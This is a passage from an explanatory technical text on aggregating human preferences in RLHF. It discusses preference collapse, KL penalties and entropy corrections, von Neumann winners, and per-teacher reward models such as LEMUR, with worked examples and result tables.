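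The results of the summarisation experiment may form a cycle. The reward-trained model beat the self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat a model that averages past policies in 51.2%, and the averaging model beat the reward-trained model in 51.0%. Margins this small may be noise, and the judge was a language model.

Disagreement between people is much better documented than cycles. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two well-known projects that trained language models on human feedback. Disagreement makes cycles possible, but it also causes a problem even when there are no cycles.

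### Preference collapse

Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences perfectly, with a score difference of $\log(51/49)$, or 0.04. A policy that maximises the score gives the first answer every time, so almost half the people never see the answer they prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of outcome "preference collapse".

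A KL penalty does not reliably prevent it, for the reasons given in the third section. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 51% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$. If the reference policy gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, the optimal policy also gives it 90% of the time at $\beta = 1$. In the paper's tests, the reference model's relative preference between two sampled responses was often close to 0 or 1, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities.

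The proposed correction starts from the desired result. Xiao and colleagues want a policy that matches the preferences in the reward model, which they define as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

They then ask which term $R(\pi(y))$ one would have to add to the reward to make this policy optimal. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every answer. Under the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant, so $R + \pi R'$, which is the derivative of $\pi R$, must equal $-\log \pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

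$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The last two terms add only constants to the objective, which leaves the entropy bonus from the second section with a temperature of 1.

It also has the weakness described there, because it leaves too much probability on nonsense. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from about 7 under a KL penalty to 2,344, and the text was unreadable. The team therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model assigns a probability above a threshold, and uses the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The thresholds tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, are far higher than the probability of any long response, so the method presumably applies them to single tokens. The paper's theorem is about whole responses and does not cover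 that case.

The evaluation used the KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. With $\beta = 1$, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and the best result for OPT-1.3B was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68. But the average response from Llama-2-7B also grew from 108 tokens to 254. Responses of similar length have less extreme probability ratios, so some of the improvement may come from length. The measure also compares the language model with a reward model, not with people who hold minority views.

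The game approach does not protect minorities either, unless there is a cycle. With two answers and a 51% majority, the von Neumann winner always gives the majority's answer. The table compares the methods for the three groups from the start of this section, assuming that all pairs are compared equally often and leaving out KL penalties.

| Group sizes (%) | Method | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
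| 40, 30, 30 | Highest Bradley–Terry score | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Preference matching | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| | Von Neumann winner | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 51, 24.5, 24.5 | Highest Bradley–Terry score | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Preference matching | 46 | 32 | 22 |
| | Von Neumann winner | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Munos and colleagues point out that when the groups are nearly equal, the equilibrium changes smoothly with their sizes, whereas the choice with the highest score jumps. But the equilibrium can also jump. If the other two groups are equal in size, the equilibrium probability of choosing A rises from 49% to 100% as the first group grows from 49% to 51% of people.

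Matching also satisfies fewer people than always giving the preferred answer. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a model that gives it 80% of the time satisfies only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them, while always giving it would satisfy 80%. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, defend matching with an argument from evolution. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same uncertain situation, and only the copies that take the rewarded action survive. If all the copies always take the likelier action, they die out the first time the other one is rewarded. So if the likelier action is rewarded 80% of the time, the population grows fastest when 80% of the copies take it and 20% take the other. This argument depends on all the copies facing the same risk, so it does not apply to a chatbot whose users simply have different tastes.

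### One reward model for each source of feedback

The methods so far pool everyone's comparisons. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, keep them apart. Their agent learns from several teachers who want different things, such as one who likes a robot to run fast and one who likes it to save energy. Training works as follows:

1. The agent explores on its own, so that the teachers will have varied behaviour to compare.
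2. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips, and the agent fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each teacher's choices.
3. The agent recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience with the latest reward models.
4. It trains a set of policies, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and then returns to the second step.

This is a multi-policy method like those in the section on Deep Sea Treasure, except that the agent has to learn the objectives. It misses the same policies as other weighted sums.

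The team tested LEMUR on three simulated movement tasks and a robot arm that closes a drawer, with programs in the role of teachers. The closest competitor, PbMORL, also trains six policies but pools the teachers' comparisons. These are the average hypervolumes, where higher is better:

| Task | LEMUR | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | $1.10 \times 10^4$ | $1.09 \times 10^4$ |
| Hopping robot | $3.67 \times 10^6$ | $2.27 \times 10^6$ |
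| Running robot | $4.86 \times 10^7$ | $4.90 \times 10^7$ |
| Closing a drawer | $2.40 \times 10^6$ | $3.03 \times 10^6$ |

LEMUR was clearly better only for the hopping robot, and the other differences are within one standard deviation. Its advantage over methods that average the teachers' rewards, or fit one reward model to all the comparisons, looks much larger in the learning curves. But the evaluation counts only the best policy in the set for each teacher, so a method with six policies can offer each teacher a different one, while those methods had a single policy for everybody.

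On the running robot, LEMUR still worked when the programs gave wrong answers up to 15% of the time. It scored more than 90% as high as an agent that knew the true rewards, even when one teacher gave a component 90% of the weight and the other gave it only 10%. The default was 3,900 comparisons per teacher, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. In a small trial with human feedback, two of the researchers acted as teachers, each making 200 comparisons in less than half an hour. The resulting policies ran in visibly different ways, but the trial does not show how well the method works with people unfamiliar with it.

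### Choosing between a game and separate scores

Suppose each of the three groups has its own reward model, which gives 2 to the group's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. With equal weights, every answer scores 3 in total, so they tie again. Separate scores still help when people do not have to share an answer, because a set of policies can give each group its favourite every time, whereas the von Neumann winner gives each group its favourite one time in three. If everyone has to receive the same answer, such as the wording of a public notice, somebody has to choose the weights.

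To learn a separate score for each group, the developer must know which group each comparison came from and collect enough from every group, which is hard if the groups are small or unknown. The game requires only the comparisons, but many of them during training. Scoring 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 120 runs of a preference model.

A game also does not account for how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. One policy always gives the third answer. Another gives the first answer two thirds of the time and the second answer one third of the time. This mixed policy has the higher average score, 0.73, but people prefer the third answer in 50.5% of comparisons between the two policies. Maximizing the average score suits a developer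 who cares about occasional excellent answers, while the game suits one who wants to please the majority in each comparison. Even the scores measure strength of preference only indirectly, since a large gap can mean that nearly everyone has the same slight preference.

Randomising can also be a problem. A von Neumann winner may give contradictory advice to a person who asks the same question twice, which is harmless for restaurant tips but worrying for medical questions. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

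Researchers have also combined the two ideas by giving each answer several numbers and computing from them preferences that can form cycles. Adikari and colleagues cite one such method, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* by Umer and colleagues (2026). Two numbers per answer are enough for the three answers here. A, B and C can be spaced equally around a circle, with the lead of one answer over another set to 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The steps from A to B, B to C and C to A are then 120 degrees each, so each answer leads the next by 0.69 and is preferred to it with a probability of two thirds. This describes the cycle exactly, but the developer still has to decide which policy to train.
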